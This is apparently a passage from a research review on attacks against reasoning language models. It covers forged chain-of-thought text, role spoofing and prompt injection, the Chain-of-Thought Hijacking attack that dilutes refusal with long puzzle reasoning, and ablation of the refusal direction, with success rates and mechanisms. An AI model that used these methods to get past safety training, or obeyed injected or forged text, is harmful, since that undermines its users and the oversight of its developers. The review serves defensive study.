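The researchers also removed some features of the style from forgeries aimed at gpt-oss-20b. The table gives the attack success rate and the forged text's average "CoTness", a score for how strongly the model represents text as its own chain of thought. The next part explains how they calculated this score.

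| Change to the forged text | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replaced "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replaced the most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Replaced the five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turned clipped fragments into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Rewrote the whole style | 20% | 10% |

The starting rate of 61% is below the same model's rate of over 80% in the main test, so the rows are best compared with each other. Sentence structure had the largest effect of any single feature. More surprisingly, replacing one phrase cut the success rate by 19 points.

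The style ablation is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the researchers changed the wording themselves and compared versions of the same forgery. Something about the wording must have caused the fall, but it is less certain that the cause was its resemblance to the model's own reasoning. The rewrite instructions asked for a more normal style, less repetition and fewer unusual terms. If a forgery stated its conclusion three times and the rewrite stated it once, the rewrite was also a weaker argument.

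Clipped, technical prose could also weaken refusals simply because it is less familiar to the model, since the requests that developers train models to refuse are mostly in ordinary language. Researchers could test this by writing the same argument in an equally odd style that does not resemble the target's reasoning, or in the reasoning style of an unrelated model. Ye and colleagues' result for the single phrase counts somewhat against this explanation, since replacing two words leaves the prose about as odd as before.

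Kuo and colleagues gave o1 a forged justification saying that the request complied with policy, and it refused. Ye and colleagues did much the same to o4-mini, and it usually complied. The models may respond differently, but the forgeries also differed. Kuo and colleagues edited the reasoning that o1 displayed to users, which they describe as summarised, so their text may not have resembled the model's actual reasoning. This could have contributed to the refusal, but the forgery's content seems to have mattered too, because their execution reasoning imitated the same displayed text and succeeded on o1.

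### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues claim more than that style affects compliance. They argue that the model internally represents the forged text as its own reasoning, and that this is why it complies. To measure the representation, they used a probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to read some property from a model's internal activations. They built it in four steps:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each. They put the copies in the tags for the system, the user, the chain of thought, the assistant's answer and a tool's output.
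2. They ran every copy through the model and recorded its activations at each token of the passage, a list of numbers called the hidden state. They left out the tags themselves.
3. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the hidden state which tags surrounded the token.
4. They applied the classifier to new text, including real conversations and attacks.

The copies contained the same words, so the wording could not help the classifier. It had to find the trace that the tags left on the hidden states of the text between them. For a token t with hidden state h, the probability of role r is

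P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. CoTness is this probability for the chain of thought. The researchers calculated "Userness" and similar scores for the other roles in the same way.

The researchers first tested the probe on a conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the chain of thought had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers. When they removed all the tags, the same reasoning had a CoTness of 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of only 2%.

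The classifier had learned to recognise tags, but its scores barely changed when the researchers removed the tags or used the wrong ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style overrides the tags when the two conflict.

These three percentages come from one conversation in one model. The researchers then tested 200 conversations in each of four models, but only on user and assistant text, not the chain of thought. Users' text still had a Userness of 76–88% when it was put in tool tags, compared with 84–99.7% in the correct tags, so the tags made some difference.

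The classifier's probabilities must add up to 100% across the roles it was trained on, even when a passage resembles none of them, so a CoTness of 85% does not mean that the model is 85% sure it wrote the text. The classifier was also trained on web text but used to score conversations, where the hidden states may differ for reasons unrelated to authorship.

Ye and colleagues shuffled conversations, removed their tags and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. Their classifier gave the system prompt a "Systemness" score of about 5%, but gave untagged text at the very start close to 100%. The researchers infer that the model itself identifies system text by its position. This is plausible, since system prompts normally come first. But the score may partly measure position, and the model may recognise system prompts in other ways that the classifier missed.

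### Whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed

If role confusion explains the attacks, forgeries with higher CoTness should succeed more often. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged reasoning had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's own reasoning in the same test. The rewritten forgeries averaged 29%. Ye and colleagues grouped all 626 forgeries, half of them rewritten, by CoTness. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

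This result adds less to the style ablation than it seems to. The original forgeries had high CoTness scores and usually succeeded, while the rewritten ones had low scores and usually failed. Combining the two sets would make success rise steeply with CoTness even if the two were unrelated within each set. The relationship within each set would be more informative.

The researchers did make this kind of comparison for ordinary prompt injections, which imitate the user and contain no forged reasoning. They wrote 212 frames for one fixed command to upload a secret file. Some frames attributed the command to the user, some attributed it to a tool, and others gave no source. They ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b and measured the Userness of the command alone. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the highest.

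Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role the frame declared. Its coefficient in their logistic regression was 6.01 (standard error 1.30), so each increase of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about e^0.601, or 1.8. Frames that made the same claim about the source could still differ in their effect, and Userness captured some of that difference.

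In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found a similar association in two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They adapted the role probes to measure Systemness and compared 2,000 prompt injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input (0.5 is no better than guessing). AUROC was 0.82 in Qwen and 0.80 in Gemma for successful attacks, and 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones.

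This supports a link between role scores and attack success, although Gupta and Tembey measured a different role and did not test forged reasoning. A measure of how far the model's attention shifted from the user's task did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. The role score is therefore not the only internal signal that accompanies a successful attack, and another may be closer to the cause.

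These results are all correlations between a score and an outcome. The style ablation does not show whether CoTness causes the success, because rewriting a forgery changes its wording, its CoTness and its success together. The wording could change how the model represents the author, which could then lead the model to comply, or the wording could affect the representation and the answer separately. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to change the representation while keeping the text the same.

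In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this type on models that do not reason before answering. They found the direction in the activations that separated commands the model should carry out from commands it should treat as data, such as those in a note it had to summarise. They then edited the activations along that direction.

In a controlled set of attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, the edit reduced the success rate from 46% to 26%. But in AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents use tools and encounter outside text meant to hijack them, the attack success rate stayed near its starting value of 34.6%. A different direction, which the researchers derived by comparing hijacked runs with runs in which the model resisted, reduced it to 21.2%. The results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, where the role direction reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 31.6%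 and the other direction reduced it to 19.5%.

Yu and colleagues also found that a classifier could identify the role from earlier layers, although editing it there never changed which tool the model chose, while editing it in later layers nearly always did. The tool-choice test used pairs of genuine user requests, one about the weather and one about arithmetic. Both requests in a pair had the same role, so the edited direction must carry some information besides role.

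These findings show that a model can contain a readable role signal that has little influence on whether an attack succeeds. They do not refute role confusion, because the models were small and old, and "role" meant the purpose of a command, not the author of a passage. Ye and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for forged reasoning, which would be to reduce a forgery's CoTness inside the model, without changing its text, and see whether the model refuses.

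Some evidence comes from a method that does not use probes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) asked models who had sent each part of a conversation. The models attributed part of a tool's output to someone else only when that part came from an injection that had fooled them. This is also a correlation, but it would be an odd coincidence if the mistakes about authorship were unrelated to the attacks. An attacker could hide the mistake by adding an instruction about how to answer questions about who sent the text.

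### Whether style is the only cue

Other experiments suggest that models can sometimes distinguish sounding like a role from being one, although Ye and colleagues say they cannot. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a claim byte-for-byte identical and changed only what surrounded it. Models flagged errors more often when the claim had a visible boundary around it, and more often still when the boundary included a role tag. Li and colleagues' comparison in the previous section suggests the same, since the same opening had a much larger effect in the model's own response than in the user's message. However, their text did not closely imitate any one model, and a better imitation might have reduced the difference.

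A chat system marks the start and end of each message with special tokens. Outside text cannot contain these tokens, so an attacker can only type ordinary characters that look like them. Edelman and colleagues call such characters fake structure. They tested fake structure and misleading content separately and compared their effects.

The content test merged several real messages into one, so that a passage written by one role appeared inside another role's message. The structure test filled the messages with random web text, which gave no hint of the author, and added fake markers. The model was then asked whether a certain phrase came from a tool. Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure.

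So style is one of several cues, and its importance varies by model. Ye and colleagues mention position and plain statements as other cues, but describe style as the dominant one. Their experiments with frames fit a mix of cues better, because simply stating that a command came from the user raised its Userness.

Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can identify every sender correctly by looking back to the role name after the last real marker, so the failure is not inherent to how language models work. They suggest that models learn less reliable methods because style, layout and markers nearly always agree in ordinary training data. A model that relies on any of them gets the right answer, so training does not penalise it for using style or layout instead of the markers.

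Their fine-tuning experiment supports this. Both kinds of misleading cue completely fooled Qwen3.5-27B at first. After training against misleading content, it resisted new examples of it but still usually failed with fake structure. Training against fake structure gave it no protection against misleading content. If the model had learned to use the real markers, either kind of training should have helped with both.

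Attacks that combine the two cues worked on models from 2026. Edelman and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare how often a model carried out a malicious task when the real user requested it and when the request was injected into a tool's output. This comparison matters because a model may refuse a task no matter who requests it.

| Model | Real user asked | Injection asked | Injection as a share of real user |
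|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

For four of the six models, an injection was about as effective as a request from the user. The difference for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error. The researchers let the attacker insert any ordinary text, without AgentDojo's usual filtering, so a deployed system with such filtering might show lower rates.

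Edelman and colleagues also criticised the original role probes, calling them "an inconsistent interpretability tool". Ye and colleagues had trained those probes on single passages. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on whole artificial conversations, and these identified successful impersonations better than the best of more than 100 versions of the original design. The original scores may therefore be a noisy measure of how the model represents roles, which is another reason not to give much weight to small differences between them.

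None of these 2026 experiments repeated the attack with forged reasoning. Edelman and colleagues injected text that imitated the user, and a model that accepts such text may still reject forged reasoning. The direct evidence for forged reasoning comes from models released in 2025. Ye and colleagues expected later models to learn to recognise their attack, but warned that if those models still identified reasoning by its style, they might also treat their own reasoning as suspect.

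## Experiments that prolong harmless reasoning before a harmful request

An attacker can influence a model's reasoning without writing or imitating any of it. In Chain-of-Thought Hijacking (October 2025), Zhao and colleagues found that models complied with nearly every harmful request that followed long, harmless puzzle reasoning. They attribute this to refusal dilution, in which the internal signal that leads a model to refuse weakens as harmless reasoning accumulates.

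### A pilot on s1-32B

The researchers first tested s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, with three lengths of reasoning. For minimal reasoning, they replaced the chain of thought with a short statement that the model had finished thinking. For natural reasoning, they let the model reason as usual. For extended reasoning, they added an instruction to work step by step. The attack success rate was 27% with minimal reasoning, 51% with natural and 80% with extended.

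These conditions differ in more than length. The minimal condition removes the reasoning, so the first increase is from a model that does not reason to one that does. The extended condition adds an instruction to reason carefully as well as at length, and a model that tries harder to be helpful may also comply more often. Budget forcing avoids this second problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged, and other researchers have tried it on harmful requests. For the pilot, Zhao and colleagues report neither the number of requests nor the number of reasoning tokens, so it is hard to say how much extra reasoning produced the increase.

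The pilot also had no puzzle. The model reasoned about the harmful request itself, so its chain of thought probably kept returning to it. If longer reasoning did cause the extra compliance, it must have done so by some means other than crowding out the request with harmless text.

### The attack on commercial models

For the main test, the researchers used the first 100 requests in HarmBench. A separate language model wrote the prompts and revised them based on whether the target model had refused and how long it had reasoned. The attack succeeded on 99% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% with o4-mini, 100% with Grok 3 Mini and 94% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers also ran three rival attacks, including H-CoT, and the best of them succeeded on 22% to 69% of requests, depending on the model.

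Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the targets. Judging errors could explain a few points in either direction, but probably not the difference between 22% and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers compared their attack only with other attacks, not with the bare requests, so the exact increase over normal behaviour is unknown.

The revisions matter more for interpreting these rates, which describe prompts that the researchers improved against the target. A single prompt fixed in advance might do much worse. As in Struppek and colleagues' prefill tests, repeated attempts can produce a high success rate even if each one rarely works. Revision also keeps any change that works, so the final success rate does not show whether a prompt got past a refusal because of its length, its wording or the way it presents the request.

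Before publishing, Zhao and colleagues reported the attack to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. All four acknowledged the report, and several were evaluating mitigations, so the rates may not hold for later models.

### Refusal as a direction in the model's activations

The researchers looked for the mechanism in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model whose activations they could read and edit. They used a method that Arditi and colleagues developed in 2024 for non-reasoning chat models. The method starts from the residual stream, the hidden state that passes through the model and that each layer adds to.

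The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Scaled to length 1, it is

v = (μ − ν) / |μ − ν|

where μ is the average for harmful instructions and ν the average for harmless ones. The refusal component is the projection of a token's activation h onto this direction:

R = h · v

A high R means the activation lies far along the direction associated with refusal. Zhao and colleagues took the direction from layer 25 of 40, where it worked best, and measured R at the last token of the input.

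To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they removed it from the activations, a step called directional ablation:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Ablation sets the activation's refusal component to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. On harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection, it raised the attack success rate from 11% to 91%. Adding the refusal direction while the model read harmless instructions reduced its compliance from 94% to 1%, as measured by a search for refusal phrases.

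The direction therefore strongly influences refusal in this model, as the dilution account requires. But ablation removes the component completely, whereas dilution would only reduce it, so this result does not show whether long reasoning weakens the signal enough to affect refusal.

### The refusal component from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens

To see how reasoning length affects the signal, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a puzzle followed by an instruction that was harmless, openly harmful, or harmful and wrapped in a well-known jailbreak template. The model wrote 47,000 tokens of reasoning about the puzzle. They cut tokens from the middle of this reasoning to make versions of 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens, ran each version through the model, and measured R at the end of the puzzle reasoning.

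With both kinds of harmful instruction, the refusal component in the later layers fell as the reasoning grew longer. The researchers graph this decline but do not state its size. They found a smaller decline in gpt-oss-20b, where memory limits restricted them to between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

This is the team's best evidence about length, because the prompt stayed the same and the shorter versions were cut from the same reasoning. But removing the middle leaves an abrupt join, and the shortest version lacks nearly all of the argument. A model might react to the join or the missing argument as well as to the length.

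A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured the refusal component at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model had turned to the instruction. They left out the next part of the full responses, a separate passage of reasoning about the instruction. The refusal component could rise again once the model starts to consider the harmful request. They also recorded only R for these versions, and did not let the model continue from each one to see whether it complied.

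A separate comparison of successful and failed attacks does not fill this gap, because the researchers measured R at the last token of the whole response, after the model had refused or complied. A difference at that point could be a result of the answer rather than its cause.

### Attention to the request

The proposed reason for the decline involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Zhao and colleagues defined an attention ratio:

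attention ratio = attention to the harmful request / attention to the puzzle in the prompt

The average fell by about a sixth, from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. The decline was clearest in layers 15 to 35. Memory limits prevented longer tests, so these measurements cover less than a tenth of the range used for the refusal component.

The ratio measures something slightly different from dilution. Within one attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention in each layer), the weights on all earlier tokens add up to 1, and new reasoning tokens take a share of this total. If nothing else changed, the request and the puzzle would lose attention in the same proportion, so their ratio would not change. A falling ratio means that the model shifted its attention from the request towards the puzzle. One would expect this shift when a model is solving a puzzle,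 and it might have as much to do with the task as with the number of tokens.

The team then selected the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose ratios fell most consistently as the reasoning got longer. Switching off selected heads weakened the refusal component more than switching off the same number of random heads. The selected heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers. The number of heads used in these comparisons is unclear, because the text describes 60 but the captions give 6.

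This experiment shows that the selected heads help produce the refusal component. According to the paper's abstract, ablating them also decreases refusal, but the experiment measured the component, not the model's answers. A more direct test would restore attention to the request, or add back the lost part of the refusal component, during a successful attack. If the model then refused, dilution would be a much better supported explanation for the attack.

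### A signal that falls at the end of reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a different pattern when models reasoned about harmful requests without long puzzles. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the model's hidden states, then applied it to each token of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, including the 7- and 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek models, the predicted probability of refusal rose early and stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, where it dropped sharply. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop.

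A gradual loss over thousands of tokens would not produce this pattern. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that suppressed refusal. Removing some of these heads lowered the attack success rate from about 32% on JailbreakBench to below 10%. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they checked how the change affected the answers. Some heads can therefore support refusal while others suppress it, and a model can lose the signal in more than one way.

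Both findings may be correct, since the models and prompts differ. Yin and colleagues also trained their probe only on final tokens, so its scores in the middle of the reasoning are less certain. Applying both measurements to the same hijacked responses, including the last tokens before the answer, would show where the signal disappears.

### Why the ablation results differ

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried directional ablation on reasoning models, but concluded that it worked less reliably than in chat models without reasoning. They built two directions for each model, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the chain-of-thought tokens. The table gives the refusal rate on 487 held-out prompts, and the mean StrongREJECT score after ablation on 24 of these prompts that all four models normally refused.

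| Model | Refusals before | After, prompt direction | After, reasoning direction | Score on 24 prompts, prompt direction | Score on 24 prompts, reasoning direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 0.56 | 0.52 |

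The refusal rates look much like Zhao and colleagues' result. For example, gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 3.5%. The argument that ablation is unreliable relies mainly on the 24 prompts, which make up only 5% of the larger set and were harmful enough for every model to refuse.

Scoring also explains some of the difference. StrongREJECT gives partial scores, while Zhao and colleagues' judge decided only whether an attack had succeeded. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored unfinished responses as 0. Ablating the prompt direction caused gpt-oss-20b to leave its reasoning unfinished in 39.9% of cases, sometimes because it repeated itself endlessly or wrote gibberish. Ablation had still removed the refusals, and the model's mean score of 0.56 works out to about 0.94 for the responses it finished.

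The two teams also built their directions from different examples. Zhao and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, so their direction may reflect how the model represents harm as well as refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues used only harmful and borderline prompts, and compared those a model consistently refused with those it consistently answered. This comes closer to isolating refusal, but the difference between the two groups is subtler and could give a weaker direction. The prompt and reasoning directions in Yamaguchi and colleagues' models also had little in common, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal.

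Results from *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) suggest that such choices matter. Working with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they compared harmful with harmless instructions, as Zhao and colleagues had done, and took their main direction from the end of the prompt. They then steered the model, shifting its activations along this direction and away from refusal. The steered model complied with 94% of 100 requests that it had always refused. In the same model, Yamaguchi and colleagues' prompt direction produced a mean score of only 0.29. The examples used to build the direction are only one possible reason for the difference, because steering and ablation are different edits and the studies used different judges.

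Yang, Meier and colleagues also varied what happened to the chain of thought:

| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The original, which led to refusal | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew during steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning weakened the effect of the steering, while new reasoning strengthened it. Much of the effect of editing a reasoning model's activations therefore comes through the text the model writes afterward. Results could vary between models if their reasoning responds differently to the edit. This alone does not explain the low scores Yamaguchi and colleagues found, because they also let the models write new reasoning after ablation.

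Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how ablation affected general ability, which Zhao and colleagues did not report. They tested each model on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In ten of the twelve comparisons, ablation lowered scores by 5–30% in relative terms. Zhao and colleagues chose their direction partly by requiring that removing it change the model's predictions only slightly, which may have limited the damage. Running both procedures on the same model and requests would show how much of the disagreement remains.

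### Whether length is the cause

The attack prompts prolong the reasoning, but they also disguise the request, and the researchers refined them against the target model. The WildJailbreak results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a disguised request can get past a refusal however long the reasoning is. The high success rates on commercial models are therefore good evidence that the combination works, but they show little about how much the longer reasoning contributes.

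Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, using 50 HarmBench requests. The attack succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort. If the three samples were independent, the standard error of the difference between any two rates would be about 9 percentage points, so the results are compatible with effort having no effect.

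The results do rule out a large increase. The 95% interval for the change in attack success from minimal to high effort runs from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 14, whereas success in the s1-32B pilot rose by 53 points. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers were unsure how directly the effort setting controls reasoning length. At minimal effort, GPT-5-mini may also have worked through the puzzle in its visible answer, which would put just as much harmless text after the request. Still, the attack did not depend on a high effort setting.

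Experiments with long inputs come closer to separating the effect of length from that of disguise. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined plainly stated requests with long, harmless passages on related subjects. They tested 80 HarmBench requests on four models that do not reason before answering. The attack's success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 23.7% to 42.5% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 23% to 29% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With Mistral-7B-v0.3, it fell from 58% to 54.5%, although the model refused less often. The researchers think the long input made this model less capable of carrying out the requests.

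Shah and colleagues conclude that length itself is a main cause, but they also found that off-topic text of the same length had much less effect on the Llama model. Puzzle reasoning is usually off-topic, so this result suggests that its length alone should do little. However, requests at the start of a long input succeeded more often than requests at the end. This gives the length explanation some support, because the model's reasoning in a hijacking attack comes after the request and puts a long stretch of text between the request and the answer.

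Longer inputs can also make models refuse more. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents openly harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of random padding. Refusals by GPT-4.1-nano rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. Refusals by Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to half the original rate according to its results section. At that length, Grok 4 Fast also failed the harmless versions of the tasks, so it was not necessarily more useful to an attacker. Hadeliya and colleagues padded the input, not the reasoning, but their results make it unlikely that more text weakens refusal as a general rule.

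Researchers would need a factorial design, like the one Brůna and colleagues used for injected reasoning, to separate the effects of length and disguise in a reasoning model. They would write a plain and a disguised version of each harmful request and pair each version with both short and long harmless reasoning. They would also fix all the wording in advance, allow the same number of attempts in every condition, record the reasoning tokens and judge the final answers. If length were the cause, longer reasoning would increase compliance with the plain requests too, whereas an effect of disguise alone would let the disguised requests succeed even after short reasoning. Length and disguise might also work only in combination.

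Zhao and colleagues' shortened versions of one long chain would suit this test, since they vary the length while keeping the puzzle the same. The model would have to continue from each version and answer the request, which the original measurements left out. The test would also need more requests than the GPT-5-mini experiment, because detecting a rise from 80% to 90% with the usual 80% power takes about 200 independent requests in each condition. A condition with equally long reasoning about the subject of the request would show whether content also matters, as it did for long inputs.

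## Experiments that change reasoning length without retraining

Other researchers have kept the request the same and changed how much the model reasons about it. They raised or lowered its effort setting, cut off its chain of thought after a set number of tokens, or kept the model from ending its reasoning. Their results conflict. OpenAI's models resisted many attacks better when they reasoned more, while DeepSeek's distilled models were safest when they did not reason at all.

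### OpenAI's tests on o1-preview and o1-mini

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models at different levels of inference-time compute, the amount of computation a model spends on answering. They raised the level by requesting more reasoning effort. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect.

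Most of the tests used rules with a single right answer. In one, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to get the model to answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. A many-shot attack filled the space between the markers with examples of wrong answers that fitted the attacker's goal. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate tended towards zero as compute increased.

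The pattern was similar when another language model wrote the attacks and had up to 25 attempts, with feedback after each failure. Against instructions planted in web pages, extra compute reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings. It even helped against soft-token attacks, in which an attacker with access to the model's weights optimises the input embeddings directly, though attacks with enough soft tokens still succeeded at every level of compute tested.

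In some cases, the attack's success rate rose and then fell as the model used more compute. With very little compute, the model rarely gave the answer the attacker wanted, which was seven times the correct one. The researchers think it had not reasoned enough to follow the attacker's pattern. A low success rate after short reasoning can therefore mean that the model could not do what the attacker wanted.

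Zaremba and colleagues also combined 60 StrongREJECT requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each request by its worst 10% of responses. This score improved almost steadily as compute increased. Then 40 participants tried to get o1-preview to break its content policies at five compute levels, without knowing which level they faced. The participants found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers tried each prompt at the other four levels.

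| Measure | Level 1 (least compute) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most compute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of 80 prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, this difference is about twice its standard error, assuming every attempt at a level had the same chance of success. The three middle levels are too close to tell apart. At the highest level, a skilled person needed only about 23 attempts on average.

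### Requests that the rules do not clearly cover

More compute did not help when the attacking language model could rewrite harmful requests freely. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level. It usually removed any sign of bad intent early on, leaving a question about information with both harmless and harmful uses. Zaremba and colleagues argue that OpenAI's policies may allow answers to such questions, and that the StrongREJECT grader was therefore counting permitted answers as failures.

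They explain another exception in the same way. Rewriting requests in the past tense raised the many-shot attack's success rate from below 5% to as much as 25%, and more compute did not clearly help. One successful attack produced a general account of how people used to plagiarise academic work.

This explanation is plausible because reasoning can help a model apply only the rules it already has. But the researchers support it with examples and do not count how many successful attacks produced harmless answers. If many of the answers were useful to an attacker, extra reasoning failed to protect against a simple and realistic method. The improvement on the StrongREJECT suite was measured on fixed jailbreaks, which were not adapted to the model.

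### Too little reasoning and too much

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker might try to prevent it. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with a "Think Less" attack. They took a many-shot attack with 64 examples and added a prompt meant to shorten the model's reasoning. This succeeded more often than the ordinary many-shot attack, especially on o1-mini, whose reasoning it shortened more than o1-preview's. The added prompt also changed what the model read, so the shorter reasoning may not explain the whole increase. The researchers point out that a developer could monitor for unusually short reasoning.

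At every requested level of compute except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than in responses near the median. The researchers call this "nerd sniping" and describe it as the model getting stuck in unproductive loops.

This does not contradict the main result. The researchers chose the effort setting, so differences between settings are evidence of its effect. Within a setting, reasoning length depended on the attack and how the model responded to it, and a confusing attack could produce both long reasoning and a wrong answer. The same caution applies to Jiang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' unsafe responses tended to be longer than their safe ones.

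The attacking language model sometimes discovered a "distraction attack" by itself, giving the target unrelated work that used an abnormal amount of compute. Zhao and colleagues built their hijacking attack on a similar idea nine months later.

### Budget forcing in open-weight models

OpenAI did not explain in detail how its effort setting changed the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, July 2025) used a public method called budget forcing on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When the chain of thought reaches a chosen length, the software adds the marker that ends the reasoning and a short phrase that introduces the answer. If the model produces this marker earlier, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. The budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

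Most models ignored unrelated instructions hidden in the data they were processing more often when they had larger budgets. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, ignored about 35% of these instructions with 100 tokens and 75% with 16,000. The rate at which it kept a key in its prompt secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests from SORRY-Bench barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every budget.

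Wu and colleagues had explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data, and they think longer reasoning helped the models notice and apply this rule. That fits OpenAI's results, where more compute helped most when the rule was clear. Wu and colleagues also suggest that ambiguity limits the benefit of longer reasoning for harmful requests.

Budget forcing changes more than reasoning length. A 100-token limit often interrupts the model in the middle of a thought, so part of QwQ-32B's improvement may come from being allowed to finish. A 16,000-token budget on a simple task may require inserting "Wait" many times, which prompts the model to reconsider what it has just written. The smallest budget was 100 tokens, so these results don't show what happens when a model does not reason at all.

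### Harmful text in a visible chain

When Wu and colleagues then scored only the chain of thought, the trend reversed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's score for prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000, and its score for protecting a secret key fell by about 60%. For harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20–40%.

The researchers explain this with a simple bound. Let pᵢ be the probability that token i is harmful, given that no earlier token was. The probability that none of the first L tokens is harmful is

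(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_L)

If every pᵢ is at least p, each factor is at most 1 − p, and the whole product is at most (1 − p)^L. Therefore

P(at least one harmful token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. With p = 0.000001, it is only 1.6% for 16,000 tokens.

The bound assumes that every token carries at least some fixed minimum risk, but the risk may fall to almost nothing once a model has decided to refuse. The probability of at least one harmful token is at most the sum of the risks at each token, p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L. If these add up to 1%, even an endless chain has at most a 1% chance of containing a harmful token. Without the fixed minimum, the only conclusion left is that adding text to a chain cannot remove harmful text already in it, which is also true of a long answer from a model that does not reason.

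The bound also applies only to reasoning that someone can read, not to the answer. A model may write harmful material in its reasoning and then refuse, as many did in Struppek and colleagues' prefill tests. Whether this matters depends on the attacker's aim. As Wu and colleagues note, a secret key is lost as soon as it appears in a visible chain, and harmful instructions may be useful there too. A prompt injection, however, usually has to affect the final output. The steepest measured decline, in resistance to prompt injection, is therefore also the least worrying, since a model that considers a planted instruction in its reasoning and then rejects it has done what its user wanted.

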